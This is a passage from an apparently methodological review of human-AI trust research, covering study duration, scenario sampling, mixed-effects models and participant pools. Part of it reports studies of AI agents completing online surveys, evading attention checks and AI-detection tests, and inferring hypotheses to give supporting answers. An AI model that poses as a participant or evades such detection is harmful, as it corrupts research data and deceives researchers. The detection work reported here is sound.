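It isn't clear whether trust recovered slowly because the sessions were spread over days or because there were so few searches. The three sessions contained only six searches, fewer trials than the warehouse workers completed in 25 minutes, and everyone did them over the same week. Researchers could measure the effect of spacing by randomly assigning some people to do all six searches in one sitting. If their trust recovered just as far, the number of searches would matter more than the time between sessions. If it recovered less, time away from the system might help restore trust.

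### Years with a planning system

De Jong points out that most research on AI-assisted decisions still uses single sessions. One exception is *Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI*, by Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2025), who studied logistics experts who had worked with an AI planning system for several years, some of them since its introduction. They had come to trust the system, although they could clearly describe its flaws.

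Frequent attempts to improve the system hindered trust because they made the system harder for the experts to understand and control. The update message that raised trust in Pareek and colleagues' experiment announced only one change. Repeated real updates make people's knowledge of a system out of date, a problem that a short experiment is too brief to show.

The experts also overrode decisions they knew were correct, to protect their colleagues' well-being. These overrides seem to show a gap in perceived alignment, since the experts cared about something that the planner's decisions didn't reflect, but a measure of reliance would count them as failures to follow good advice. People who use an AI for 14 minutes don't have this reason to override it, because they have no colleagues to protect.

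Accounts like these can't replace an experiment, because they contain no comparison group and no trust ratings from before and after a particular error. The people who still work with a system after several years may also be those who had good experiences with it, while colleagues who lost trust early have moved to other work.

### What longer studies cost

Dropout is the most serious drawback of a longer study. Zafari and colleagues first ran a seven-week pilot with one text a week. Seventy-five people took part and 13 finished. The researchers then cut the study to seven days and, at the same time, replaced a prize draw with payment for performance, so it isn't clear which change did more to keep people in.

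Trust can appear to recover when people drop out of a study. Suppose 100 people have an average trust of 4 after an error, and the 30 most disappointed, who average 2, don't return. The average among the remaining 70 is 4.86, almost a point higher, even though nobody's trust changed. Comparing each remaining person with their own earlier rating removes this false rise, but the result then applies only to people who were willing to stay. A study should also report how the people who left had rated the AI.

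Paying people to return creates a different problem. Tolmeijer and colleagues offered a bonus for coming back, which is a sensible way to retain participants. But the bonus hides what may be the clearest sign of lost trust, because outside a study, someone who has lost trust in an assistant can stop using it.

The payments also show why short sessions are so common. Participants in the seven-day study could earn up to €52.50, while Li and Steyvers paid at most $1.75 for a nine-minute session. A researcher can recruit about thirty people for the short session for what one participant costs in the week-long study.

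Within a single sitting, the main problems are fatigue and practice. Fatigue may explain part of the slow decline in trust over Fan and colleagues' 40 tasks. Practice can raise or lower trust. People who get better at a task catch more of the AI's errors, which lowers their trust, but they also get better at telling which of its answers they can use.

Finally, asking about trust may change it. Participants in the trivia study gave two ratings for each of 20 answers. A question about trust immediately after a wrong answer draws attention to the mistake, and people may then adjust their next rating to be consistent with their last one. The simulated week in Oh and colleagues' study made this easier by displaying the earlier score. The warehouse researchers asked only three questions each time to limit interruptions to the work. To test whether repeated questions affect trust, researchers can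 ask a random half of participants only once, at the end. If their final trust matches that of the people who answered throughout, the repeated questions probably had little effect.

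## How many scenarios does a study need?

A study needs enough scenarios to show that its result doesn't depend on the particular ones its researchers chose. The number depends on how much the effect varies from one scenario to another. Four may be enough if the effect is nearly the same in all of them, but a study may need 16 or 40 if the effect varies more. Adding participants or trials can't make up for having too few scenarios.

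Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, illustrates how much can change between scenarios. The 104 participants read about a robot making pancakes and a search-and-rescue drone, each in three situations. For every situation, they compared two explanations of what the machine had done. The full explanation gave all the machine's reasons for an action, while the shorter one gave only the reasons for choosing that action over a particular alternative.

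People preferred the shorter explanation in the first two situations and the full one in the next two, and had no clear preference in the last two. All four preferences were statistically significant. Testing only the first two situations would have led to the opposite recommendation from testing only the next two.

Using only one machine wouldn't have prevented this, because the first three situations all involved the pancake robot. In the third, the short explanation compared flipping the pancake with a spatula to flipping it by throwing it, so it left out that the pancake was ready to flip. Winikoff suggests that people may not have considered throwing it a likely alternative, in which case the explanation covered a choice they weren't wondering about.

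### Scenarios are a sample

Researchers usually treat their participants as a sample of the people who might have taken part. The psychologist Egon Brunswik argued that the situations in an experiment are also a sample. According to an essay from the Brunswik Society (2022), he accused psychologists of a "double standard" because they chose participants carefully but assumed without argument that their results would hold outside the laboratory.

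Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, make the same point in statistical terms. Most analyses treat participants as a random factor, meaning that the people in the study represent others. Researchers who also want to draw conclusions about other scenarios should treat scenarios as a random factor too. Judd and colleagues cite work going back to Herbert Clark in 1973 showing that researchers who don't do this report far too many effects that may not replicate with new materials. Tal Yarkoni has since argued more broadly that psychologists' claims often generalize far beyond the variation their statistical models allow for.

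A whole field can make this mistake. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* (Westfall, Judd and Kenny, 2015) discusses the "risky shift", the finding that groups make riskier decisions than individuals do. Almost all the research used one set of dilemmas, which later turned out to be highly unrepresentative. Repeating those experiments with new participants could only confirm what happens with those dilemmas. The paper therefore recommends that replications use new scenarios as well as new participants, and often more scenarios than the original study.

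### One scenario for each kind of mistake

Using few scenarios does the most harm when each condition has its own scenarios. In *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation*, Wells and Windschitl (1999) consider experiments that compare one man with one woman, or one child with one adult, and draw conclusions about sex or age. They argue that such an experiment has a sample size of one, however many people take part.

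Research on child witnesses illustrates the risk of using a single scenario. Some studies had found children less credible than adults, some more credible, and others no different. Most had shown mock jurors a video of one child or one adult giving the same scripted testimony. In 1989, Wells and two colleagues instead used 42 witnesses (14 eight-year-olds, 14 twelve-year-olds and 14 adults) and had seven people judge each one. Credibility varied far more within each age group than between groups. A randomly chosen eight-year-old had about an even chance of seeming more credible than a randomly chosen adult, so the earlier studies could easily have contradicted one another by chance.

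Researchers can miss this problem even when they know about it. Wells and Windschitl emailed psychology students and academics a description of an invented study in which 88% of people gave directions to a man and only 57% gave them to a woman. One version referred to "the male accomplice" and "the female accomplice". The other named them Frank Miller and Judy Tendore, which made it clearer that the study compared only one man with one woman and so couldn't show that people are less helpful to women in general. Readers generally overlooked the problem unless the description made it obvious.

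Ashktorab and colleagues used one scenario for each kind of chatbot mistake, so their results show only that people were more willing to trust the chatbot after it gave a wrong booking time than after it invented a reference. A study would need several scenarios of each kind to show that people forgive small errors more readily than made-up information.

Wells and Windschitl are less worried about experiments that use the same scenario in every condition. In Kox and colleagues' experiment, a scouting partner explained an explosion as either an error or a choice. An explosion came before both explanations, so it can't account for the difference in results between them. That difference might still be larger or smaller after another kind of failure.

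### Where the margin of error comes from

Suppose a study tests whether explanations raise trust. Each of n people rates k scenarios once, half with an explanation and half without. The researchers counterbalance the design. With four scenarios, for example, half the people see A and B explained and C and D unexplained, and the other half see the reverse.

The estimated effect is the average rating with explanations minus the average rating without. Differences between generous and harsh raters cancel out, as in any within-subjects design, and so do differences between scenarios that attract high or low ratings whatever the condition. Three sources of variation remain:

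- **Scenarios.** The effect of an explanation varies between scenarios, with a standard deviation of t. The study averages over k scenarios, which gives a variance of t² ÷ k.
- **People.** The effect also varies between people, with a standard deviation of w. Averaging over n people gives w² ÷ n.
- **Everything else.** Individual ratings vary for other reasons, with a standard deviation of s. Each condition has nk ÷ 2 ratings, so its average has a variance of 2s² ÷ (nk). The difference between two such averages has twice that variance, 4s² ÷ (nk).

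Adding them together gives:

variance of the estimated effect = t²/k + w²/n + 4s²/(nk)

The standard error is the square root of this variance, and the usual 95% margin of error is about twice the standard error. For example, if t and w are both 0.5 points and s is 1 point, then with 100 people and four scenarios the variance is 0.0625 + 0.0025 + 0.01 = 0.075, so the standard error is 0.27.

| People | Scenarios | Ratings | Standard error |
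|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 400 | 0.27 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 4,000 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 16 | 1,600 | 0.14 |
| 25 | 16 | 400 | 0.19 |

Recruiting ten times as many people barely reduces the standard error, because most of the variance comes from the scenarios. Using four times as many scenarios nearly halves it. Even 25 people rating 16 scenarios give a more precise estimate than 1,000 people rating four.

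The standard error can't fall below t ÷ √k, which is 0.25 with four scenarios, however many people take part. If explanations really raised trust by 0.5 points on average, that effect would be at most two standard errors from zero, and the study would detect it about half the time at best. *Replicating Studies* makes the general point that a study's chance of detecting an effect typically doesn't approach 100% as the number of participants grows. *Statistical Power and Optimal Design in Experiments* (2014), by the same three researchers, provides methods for planning such studies.

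### When the analysis leaves scenarios out

Many analyses assume that the effect is the same in every scenario, which means setting t to zero. The calculated standard error then contains only the other two terms and is too small. The next table shows the same example if explanations have no effect on average but help in some scenarios and hurt in others.

| People | Scenarios | Actual standard error | Calculated without t | Chance of a "significant" effect |
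|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 42% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 78% |
| 100 | 16 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 33% |

The chance in the last column should be 5%. With four scenarios, it rises from 42% to 78% as the study grows from 100 people to 1,000, because the larger study measures the average effect in those scenarios very precisely and that average is rarely exactly zero. The result is correct for those four scenarios, and the error comes only from applying it to others.

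The triage pilot with 263 civilians had this structure, with many ratings of only four dilemmas.

### A model with both people and scenarios

A mixed-effects model can include both kinds of variation. It is called "mixed" because it combines fixed effects, such as the average effect of an explanation, with random ones that differ between people or scenarios. In words:

rating = overall average + average effect of the condition + how this person differs + how this scenario differs + everything else

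People and scenarios can each differ in two ways, in their general level of ratings and in how much the condition affects them. In symbols, the model for person i and scenario j is:

Yᵢⱼ = β₀ + β₁cᵢⱼ + Pᵢ + Sⱼ + (Wᵢ + Tⱼ)cᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼ

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Yᵢⱼ | The rating |
| β₀ | The overall average |
| cᵢⱼ | The condition: +½ with an explanation, −½ without |
| β₁ | The average effect of an explanation |
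| Pᵢ | How generously this person rates in general |
| Sⱼ | How high ratings of this scenario are in general |
| Wᵢ | How far the effect on this person differs from the average (standard deviation w) |
| Tⱼ | How far the effect in this scenario differs from the average (standard deviation t) |
| eᵢⱼ | Everything else (standard deviation s) |

Judd and colleagues recommend coding the conditions with numbers centred on zero. With codes of 0 and 1, Pᵢ and Sⱼ would describe only the condition coded 0. When each person rates each scenario once, the last term also includes personal reactions to particular scenarios, such as a nurse's reaction to a medical one, because they can't be separated from noise.

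Tⱼ is the most important term here, and researchers can easily leave it out. A model that includes Sⱼ but not Tⱼ allows some scenarios to have higher ratings than others, but it still treats the explanation as equally helpful in all of them.

Including Tⱼ doesn't solve the problem if there are very few scenarios. The model estimates t from the differences between the scenarios' effects, and with four scenarios there are only four effects to compare. If those effects have a standard deviation of 0.5, the 95% range for the true t is about 0.3 to 1.9, even ignoring noise in the ratings. With 16 scenarios and the same standard deviation, it is about 0.4 to 0.8.

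The estimate can also be zero when t isn't, and the model then gives the same overconfident answer as one without Tⱼ. If the true t is 0.2 and 100 people rate four scenarios, this happens about a third of the time, because noise can hide real differences between scenarios. With 16 scenarios, it happens about 6% of the time. With one scenario, the model can't estimate t at all.

### Seven explained charts

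*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, November 2026) gives some idea of how large t is in practice. The study tested charts meant to show how an AI reached its predictions. Such charts can be hard to read, so the researchers had a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, write an explanation of each one. The study used seven scenarios, including credit risk, bike rentals and faulty circuit boards.

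The 128 participants saw every scenario twice, once with only the chart and once with the written explanation added. Each time, they rated from 1 to 5 how well they understood the model and how much they trusted its prediction. This produced 1,782 complete assessments. The explanations raised understanding by 0.35 points and trust by 0.26.

| Scenario | Average understanding | Average trust |
|---|---|---|
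| Predicting someone's job from a biography | 4.26 | 4.18 |
| Mortality risk | 3.90 | 3.90 |
| Credit risk | 3.88 | 3.93 |
| Bike rentals | 3.81 | 3.90 |
| Heart attack risk | 3.70 | 3.86 |
| Faulty circuit boards | 3.63 | 3.78 |
| Causes of manufacturing quality | 3.32 | 3.65 |

Average understanding differs by 0.94 points between the highest and lowest scenarios, nearly three times the effect of the explanations. For trust, the gap is 0.53 points, about twice the explanations' effect. If one group had seen the job scenario with an explanation and another had seen the manufacturing scenario without one, most of the difference between them would have come from the scenarios. Truss and colleagues avoided this problem by using all seven scenarios both with and without explanations.

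To see how much the effect itself varies, we need the gain in understanding within each scenario rather than these averages. The gains ranged from 0.19 for the job prediction to 0.53 for the circuit boards. A spread of this size could easily be noise (p = .43), so the best estimate of t is close to zero. But seven scenarios are too few to rule out moderate variation, and the published test and standard error are compatible with a t of up to about 0.2.

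The study's main model leaves out both w and t. When Truss and colleagues added w, allowing explanations to help some people more than others, the standard error for understanding rose from 0.041 to 0.066. They didn't add t, but if t were 0.2, the standard error would rise to about 0.10. The effect on understanding would still be 3.5 standard errors from zero, so it probably extends to other scenarios like these seven.

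Truss and colleagues also repeated the analysis seven times, leaving out a different scenario each time. The effect on understanding stayed between 0.32 and 0.38, so the result didn't depend on any single scenario. They found similar effects in a second sample of 63 people, who saw explanations from an older language model. But both samples used the same seven scenarios, so neither check can show whether the effects would hold in a new one.

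### Choosing a number

Researchers who have a rough idea of t can use the variance formula to choose the number of scenarios. The table assumes 100 people and, as before, w = 0.5 and s = 1. It rounds the number of scenarios up to an even number so that each person can see half of them in each condition.

| Spread of the effect between scenarios (t) | Scenarios for a standard error of 0.15 | Scenarios for a standard error of 0.10 |
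|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 40 |

A study usually has an 80% chance of detecting an effect about 2.8 times its standard error. A standard error of 0.15 is therefore enough to detect effects of about 0.42 points, and 0.10 is enough for about 0.28. Most apologies and explanations in this field have effects of that size or smaller, so 8 to 12 scenarios would be a sensible minimum where the effect varies little.

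Using four scenarios is risky even where the table allows it, because four are too few to check the assumed value of t. The explained charts are also a fairly favourable case, since every explanation followed the same six-part structure. In Winikoff's study, the preference reversed between scenarios, which suggests a much larger t.

### How selection narrows a claim

The formula assumes that the scenarios are a random sample of those the researchers want to draw conclusions about. In practice, researchers pick scenarios that suit the experiment. Park and colleagues, who varied whether an adviser matched people's decisions or their reasons, describe how they chose theirs in unusual detail. They started from a published collection of everyday dilemmas that people might take to a chatbot.

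| Requirement | Dilemmas left |
|---|---|
| Everyday dilemmas in the collection | 200 |
| Two language models agree that the options rest on opposing types of value | 39 |
| They also name the same two values | 37 |
| Both rate those values as a good fit | 25 |
| Both consider the dilemma everyday and open to reasonable disagreement | 18 |
| The rewritten dilemma and its four replies pass an automatic check | 12 |
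| Final choice after checks by human readers, two for each pair of values | 8 |

Requiring the two sides to involve opposing values, such as caring for a friend and getting ahead at work, removed the most dilemmas. Of the 200 dilemmas, one model classified 57 as meeting this requirement and the other classified 49. More often, the two sides involved values that are generally compatible, such as caring for one person and keeping a family secure.

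Park and colleagues had a good reason for this requirement. They needed replies that argued for the same option from clearly different values, and replies based on similar values would be hard to tell apart. But they acknowledge that their sample covers "one slice" of everyday dilemmas. Their findings about which adviser people prefer may not apply to the other four-fifths of the collection, or to dilemmas in which almost everyone agrees on the answer.

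Park and colleagues calculated margins of error by repeatedly drawing new samples of participants from their data, always with the same eight dilemmas. The margins therefore show how much the results might change with different people, but not with different dilemmas. Drawing new samples of dilemmas as well would have included some of the uncertainty from the choice of dilemmas, although eight is a small number to draw from.

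Selection does more damage when it favours the result researchers hope to find. If they try out 20 scenarios and keep the five in which an apology worked best, the main study will probably overstate the benefit of apologies. Researchers can avoid this by setting their requirements before they see any trust ratings, as Park and colleagues did with their filters, and then choosing at random from the scenarios that pass.

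Even carefully selected scenarios can contain details that affect the result. The explanation for the circuit-board chart included the fact that such charts had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%, which is a reason to trust the AI even without understanding the chart. This scenario also had the largest gain in understanding. Truss and colleagues found that two of their seven explanations contained such favourable figures. Without those two scenarios, the effect on trust fell from 0.26 to 0.21, so the figures may account for a small part of the effect.

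A commentary in the journal *Social Psychology* recommends writing several versions of each vignette. For example, one version of the circuit-board explanation could include the accuracy figures and another could omit them, which would show how much difference the figures make.

### What people carry over

When people rate several scenarios, practice, fatigue and comparisons with earlier scenarios affect their later ratings. Randomizing the order for each person, as Park and colleagues did, spreads these effects evenly across the scenarios but doesn't remove them.

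Conditions can also affect one another. Half of Truss and colleagues' participants rated all seven charts alone and then all seven with explanations, and the other half did the reverse. Explanations raised understanding by 0.46 points among people who started without them, but by only 0.25 points among people who started with them. Truss and colleagues suggest that explanations help more after people have struggled with a chart on their own.

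The averages for each pass suggest a simpler explanation. The paper reports the first-pass averages, and the second-pass averages can be calculated from those and the overall averages because each pass supplied half the ratings.

| | Understanding, first pass | Understanding, second pass | Trust, first pass | Trust, second pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chart alone | 3.56 | 3.66 | 3.83 | 3.69 |
| Chart with explanation | 3.91 | 4.01 | 3.92 | 4.10 |
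| Difference | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.41 |

Understanding was about 0.10 points higher on the second pass in both conditions, probably because people had already seen the charts. This rise adds to the apparent benefit of the explanations for people who got them second and reduces it for people who got them first. Averaging the two orders cancels out the rise, which is the purpose of counterbalancing.

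On the first pass, when nobody had seen both versions, explanations raised trust by only 0.09 points, which could easily be chance (p = .40). On the second pass, the difference was 0.41 points. By then people could compare the two versions, which may have lowered their trust in charts without explanations and raised it in charts with them.

But the two passes also had different groups in each condition. If the people who began without explanations were more trusting by about 0.16 points, the true effect would be 0.25 on both passes. The design can't separate these two possibilities. As Truss and colleagues acknowledge, their evidence about trust depends on people comparing both versions. Someone who uses an AI outside a study will normally see only one version.

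### Different scenarios for different people

A study can use many scenarios without asking anyone to rate them all. Suppose researchers write 40 scenarios and show each of 100 people a different set of eight, four in each condition. Each scenario then gets 20 ratings, ten per condition. With t, w and s as in the earlier example, the standard error is 0.12. If all 100 people rated the same eight scenarios, the standard error would be 0.20, though each person would do the same amount of work.

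The drawback is that researchers can learn little about any single scenario from 20 ratings, so this design suits questions about the average effect. They also have to write and check five times as many scenarios. Language models have made the writing quicker, but the checking is still a substantial job. Park and colleagues had a model produce each dilemma and its four replies together, and a third of the dilemmas failed the automatic check that followed.

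### Why recovery studies often contain only one violation

Using many scenarios is hardest in studies of trust recovery, because participants who have watched an AI fail may start the next scenario with less trust and expect another failure. The second search in the drone study carries this risk. Introducing the next AI as a different system may help, but participants can still draw conclusions about AI in general from the first failure.

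Time is another obstacle, because each violation needs trials before and after it. Pareek and colleagues used 30 trials for one run of errors. Sixteen such runs would take 480 trials, and participants would tire long before finishing.

Many researchers therefore settle for one violation, such as the firefighting robot's refusal or the wrong answer in the trivia study. The results may be accurate for that event, but they don't show how much another violation would have changed the outcome. Repeating the same kind of error, as the warehouse robot did, shows the effect of repetition but adds little variety.

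The solution is to vary the violation between people. Each participant experiences one failure, but different participants experience different ones, and each failure occurs both with and without an apology. People's general tendency to rate high or low no longer cancels out, because each person sees only one condition. If p is the standard deviation of that tendency, the variance becomes:

variance of the estimated effect = t²/k + (4p² + w² + 4s²)/n

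In a study of 400 people, with p and s at 1 and t and w at 0.5, the standard error for the effect of an apology across violations in general is 0.52 if everyone experiences the same violation. It falls to 0.18 if the researchers use 20 violations, with 20 people for each. Each participant still sees the AI fail only once, so the session doesn't get longer.

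## Who takes part, and do their ratings predict what they do?

Most participants in these studies are crowd workers, students or professionals. The choice of group affects how small an effect a study can detect and whether participants can tell a good AI decision from a bad one. Trust ratings are usually a weak predictor of what people do with an AI's output, so researchers studying reliance have to measure it directly.

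### Crowd workers, students and experts

Crowd workers do short tasks online for small payments. Researchers can recruit hundreds of them quickly but can't see whether they are concentrating. Students in a laboratory are easier to supervise and can work with a physical robot, though they tend to be alike in age and education. Experts know the field and may have to deal with the consequences of an AI's decisions, but few of them have time for experiments.

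The table shows the margin of error, in standard deviations, for the difference between two groups in a hypothetical study that compares an apology with silence. The group sizes are invented, and the formula is the same as for the trivia study.

| Participants | People per group | Margin of error | What the sample permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 200 | 0.20 | Detecting small effects, testing many scenarios |
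| Students in a laboratory | 20 | 0.63 | Physical robots, eye tracking, few distractions |
| Experts | 10 | 0.89 | Decisions that need specialist knowledge |

The civilians in the triage pilot lacked the medical training needed to judge the AI. Their ratings therefore can't show whether a medic would delegate to the same algorithm, and a larger sample of civilians wouldn't change that.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) made up for the shortage of experts by collecting many decisions from each one. Nine teams, made up of 23 experienced quiz players, competed in tournaments with AI teammates and made 1,440 decisions about whether to adopt an AI's answer. A bad decision lost them points in a contest they cared about. But nine teams are too few to show how others would behave.

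### The same task with different people

In the drone study, military personnel regained a larger share of their lost trust than civilians did. Pak et al. (2017), in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust?*, compared young adults, military personnel and older adults across consumer electronics, banking, transport and health. They also varied how reliable the technology was and whether it supplied information or made decisions. Trust depended on the combination of all these factors. The gap between students and older adults may therefore change with the technology, so researchers can't correct a student sample by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

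Whether people take part online or in person may matter less than who they are. Gor and colleagues ran one tournament online and one in person, and found no significant differences in accuracy, in how often teams switched answers, or in how they silenced their AI teammates. With nine teams, they could easily have missed a moderate difference, and keen quiz players probably concentrate in either setting.

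### Screening out careless answers

Researchers usually look for careless participants by including attention checks, such as an instruction to pick a particular answer, and by flagging people who finish implausibly fast or give long runs of identical answers.

All of these checks can go wrong. A run of identical answers is suspicious only if some items are reversed. One robot questionnaire measures benevolence with five positive statements, such as "The robot is concerned about my welfare", and someone who thinks well of the robot could honestly answer 6 to all five. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tried 12 tests for detecting AI on 211 people who took the survey in person. Some of the tests each wrongly flagged more than 16% of them. At that rate, a study of 400 real people would exclude at least 64.

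Excluding people who fail an attention check biases the results most when the check comes after the violation, because people who have lost patience with the AI may also stop reading carefully. Suppose 100 people get an apology and 100 don't. Five people in the first group and 20 in the second fail the check. They would have rated their trust at 2, while everyone else averages 4. With everyone included, the apology group would average 3.9 and the other group 3.6. After the exclusions, both groups average 4, so the apology appears to have no effect.

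| | With apology | Without apology | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 3.9 | 3.6 | 0.3 |
| Only those who passed | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 |

The screening has removed the whole effect of the apology. Researchers can avoid this by putting the check before the groups diverge and reporting the results with and without the excluded people.

### Answers written by AI

Online studies now have another problem. Some participants paste in answers from a chatbot, and others could hand the whole survey to an AI agent. Critics of the more alarming research, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that it confuses these cases with agents that run their own accounts on a survey platform, which would be much harder to set up. (One of the five critics works for Prolific, a large platform, and another used to advise it.)

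In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a five-minute survey about drones on Prolific and Amazon's MTurk in summer 2025. They flagged people who both copied survey text and pasted in text from elsewhere, who pasted text into every open question, or who admitted using AI. Other researchers have looked for surveys that an AI agent completed.

| Study | What it counted | MTurk | Other platforms |
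|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Malkin | Signs of AI help with written answers | 83.7% | 8% (Prolific) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Failed at least one of five AI tests | 41% | 6% (Prolific) to 19.6% (Qualtrics) |
| Study funded by Prolific, April 2026 | Text probably not written by a human | About 16% | Under 1% (12 companies) |

The last row comes from Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* The article also reports an objection that outsiders can't test Prolific's detection tool. Zhang and colleagues worked independently of the platform, and their result for Prolific is nearly as reassuring. Of the people who took the survey in person, 2.4% failed a test, so if the tests catch every AI agent, at most about 4% of the Prolific sample would be AI.

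Estimates of how many participants use AI are higher when the definition of AI use is looser. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports that 45% of participants in a Prolific pilot copied or pasted something on a page with an open question. Copying or pasting is weak evidence of AI use, since people also do it to look up words or move their own text around.

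Mechanical Turk, the worst of these platforms, no longer exists. TechSpot's *Amazon is shutting down Mechanical Turk after more than 20 years* (2026) gives its closing date as 30 September 2026. The figures still matter for interpreting recent studies that used the platform, including the triage pilot.

### Catching and discouraging AI answers

Traditional screening doesn't catch AI answers reliably. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an agent that passed 99.8% of standard attention checks. Minimum completion times don't help much either, since suspected AI users in Xu and Malkin's study took a median of 606 seconds, compared with 372 for everyone else. Comprehension questions were more useful. Other participants got 90.9% of them right, but suspected AI users got only 67.4%, perhaps because they used AI for the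 written answers and clicked through the other questions at random.

The most effective test in the study by Zhang and colleagues analysed typing, looking for unnaturally fast or even keystrokes and suspicious pasting. Other tests used questions that an AI can answer but most people can't, or invisible text telling an AI to give an odd reply. The tests caught every commercial agent that worked alone, but when a person helped one agent, ChatGPT Atlas, they caught only two-thirds of the surveys. An expert who knew the tests in advance built an agent that evaded every test it attempted. Running that agent cost $6.23 for a survey that paid $1, so using it would have lost money, but this protection will weaken as AI gets cheaper.

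Attempts to stop participants from using AI have had mixed results. When Xu and Malkin blocked copying and pasting on MTurk, 29.4% of responses were useless, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies. On Prolific, they flagged nobody in the group they had asked not to use AI and four of 50 in the group they hadn't asked, but that difference could be due to chance (p ≈ .12). *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) warns that asking people not to use AI might give them the idea of using it.

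How far AI answers distort a study depends on whether they respond to the experiment. If c is the share of AI answers:

observed effect = (1 − c) × effect among people + c × effect among AI answers

Suppose an apology raises people's trust by 0.5 points. If 41% of answers come from AI whose ratings are unaffected by the apology, the study will measure an increase of about 0.3 points. But Westwood's agent could also infer a researcher's hypothesis and give answers that supported it. If the AI answers show a one-point increase, the study will measure about 0.7. If 6% of answers came from AI, the two results would be 0.47 and 0.53.

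Average ratings can also be distorted, especially in research about AI, because people who let an AI answer for them may well give unusual answers about trusting one. Zhang and colleagues asked how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. The average rating was 2.33 on MTurk and 0.86 in person, but removing the flagged responses lowered the MTurk average to 1.22.

### Ways of measuring reliance

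Researchers can observe several kinds of behaviour, each of which has causes other than trust.

| Measure | What researchers record | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | The final answer matches the AI's | The person would have chosen it anyway |
| Switching | Someone who disagreed adopts the AI's answer | Doubt about their own answer |
| Checking | The person looks at sources or monitors the AI | Habit, spare time, workplace rules |
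| Delegation | The AI acts without the person seeing its output first | Boredom or a heavy workload |
| Costly choice | The person stakes money or points on the AI | A taste for risk |

It is hard to tell from conversations alone whether people check an AI's answers. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that chat records capture what users say next but mostly not what they believe or decide. Someone who ends a chat after one answer may have accepted it or gone to look it up.

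*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) includes a costly choice based on a standard trust game. Participants received 100 points, worth real money, and sent any number of them, x, to an AI. The researchers tripled that amount, and the AI decided how many points, y, to return:

participant's payoff = (100 − x) + y

If someone sends 40 points, the AI receives 120. They finish with 110 points if it returns 50, and with 60 if it returns nothing. Sending points therefore comes close to the definition of trust as willingness to be vulnerable. But participants knew that the AI was trying to maximise its own points, so the game measures whether they expected it to return some anyway. Someone could reasonably send it nothing and still follow its medical advice.

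Teams of quiz players could mute an AI so that it couldn't answer for them, but they still saw its suggestions in the next part of the game, where they had the final say. A team could therefore refuse to delegate to an AI and still use its suggestions, so no single trust rating could predict both decisions.

### Why agreement isn't enough

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) notes that people may follow an AI's advice simply because their own answer was the same. Suppose that a person and an AI each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and that their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree whenever both are right or both are wrong:

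0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%

A researcher would record 68% agreement even if the person never looked at the AI's answers. To separate influence from overlap, the researcher can ask for an answer first, then show the AI's answer, then ask again:

switch rate = times the person moved to the AI's answer ÷ times they first disagreed with it

If people never abandon an answer that the AI shares, the two measures are connected:

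final agreement = initial agreement + (1 − initial agreement) × switch rate

With a switch rate of 25%, this person ends up agreeing with the AI 76% of the time. Someone who gets only 55% of the questions right starts at 53% agreement and ends at about 65% with the same switch rate. The more knowledgeable person looks more trusting when trust is measured by agreement, although both switched at the same rate.

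People who record a first answer may feel committed to it. Measuring whether they switch answers also misses some effects of an AI agreeing with them. In Gor and colleagues' study, teams saw answers from two AIs. When one AI repeated a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt a correct suggestion 64.5% of the time.

### Do trust ratings predict reliance?

People's trust ratings do predict what they do, but usually not well. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies of automation and found that the average correlation between trust and dependence across people was quite low. Exceptions include an older experiment in which Muir and Moray found a high correlation between operators' trust in an automatic controller and their use of it. Operators who trusted the controller more also monitored it less. They could switch to manual control, so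 choosing whether to use the controller was close to answering whether they trusted it.

In a study of dermatologists, *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, trust explained 5.8% of the variation in how far they moved towards the AI's advice, which is a typical figure and equals a correlation of about 0.24. Dermatologists who trusted the AI more switched to its answer more often when it was right and they had been wrong, but they also kept their own answer less often when they had been right and the AI was wrong.

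The paper reports that trust explains 24.1% and 21% of the variation in these two behaviours, but those figures appear to be correlations mislabelled as shares. Calculating the shares from the published test statistics (F = 13.9 and 10.2) as F ÷ (F + 222) gives 5.9% and 4.4%.

Some of the weakness comes from noisy measurement. Suppose people's true switch rates average 50% with a standard deviation of 20 points, and each person disagrees with the AI only eight times. Chance then accounts for about 40% of the variation in the measured rates, so their reliability is 0.6. If the trust questionnaire has a reliability of 0.9:

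observed correlation = true correlation × √(0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 0.73 × true correlation

A true correlation of 0.33 would therefore appear as 0.24. Even with perfect measurement, trust would explain only about 11% of the variation.

A correlation can also mislead when researchers pool different conditions. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a fact-checking experiment, reports a correlation of 0.425 between trust and agreement with the AI across all participants, but negative correlations within each of the three conditions (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35). This can happen if one version of the AI attracts both more trust and more agreement, while within each version the more trusting people agree slightly less. But average trust and agreement would have to differ between conditions by two standard deviations or more. That would be a remarkably large effect for a change of explanation, so these figures need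 checking before anyone relies on them.

### When trust and behaviour change separately

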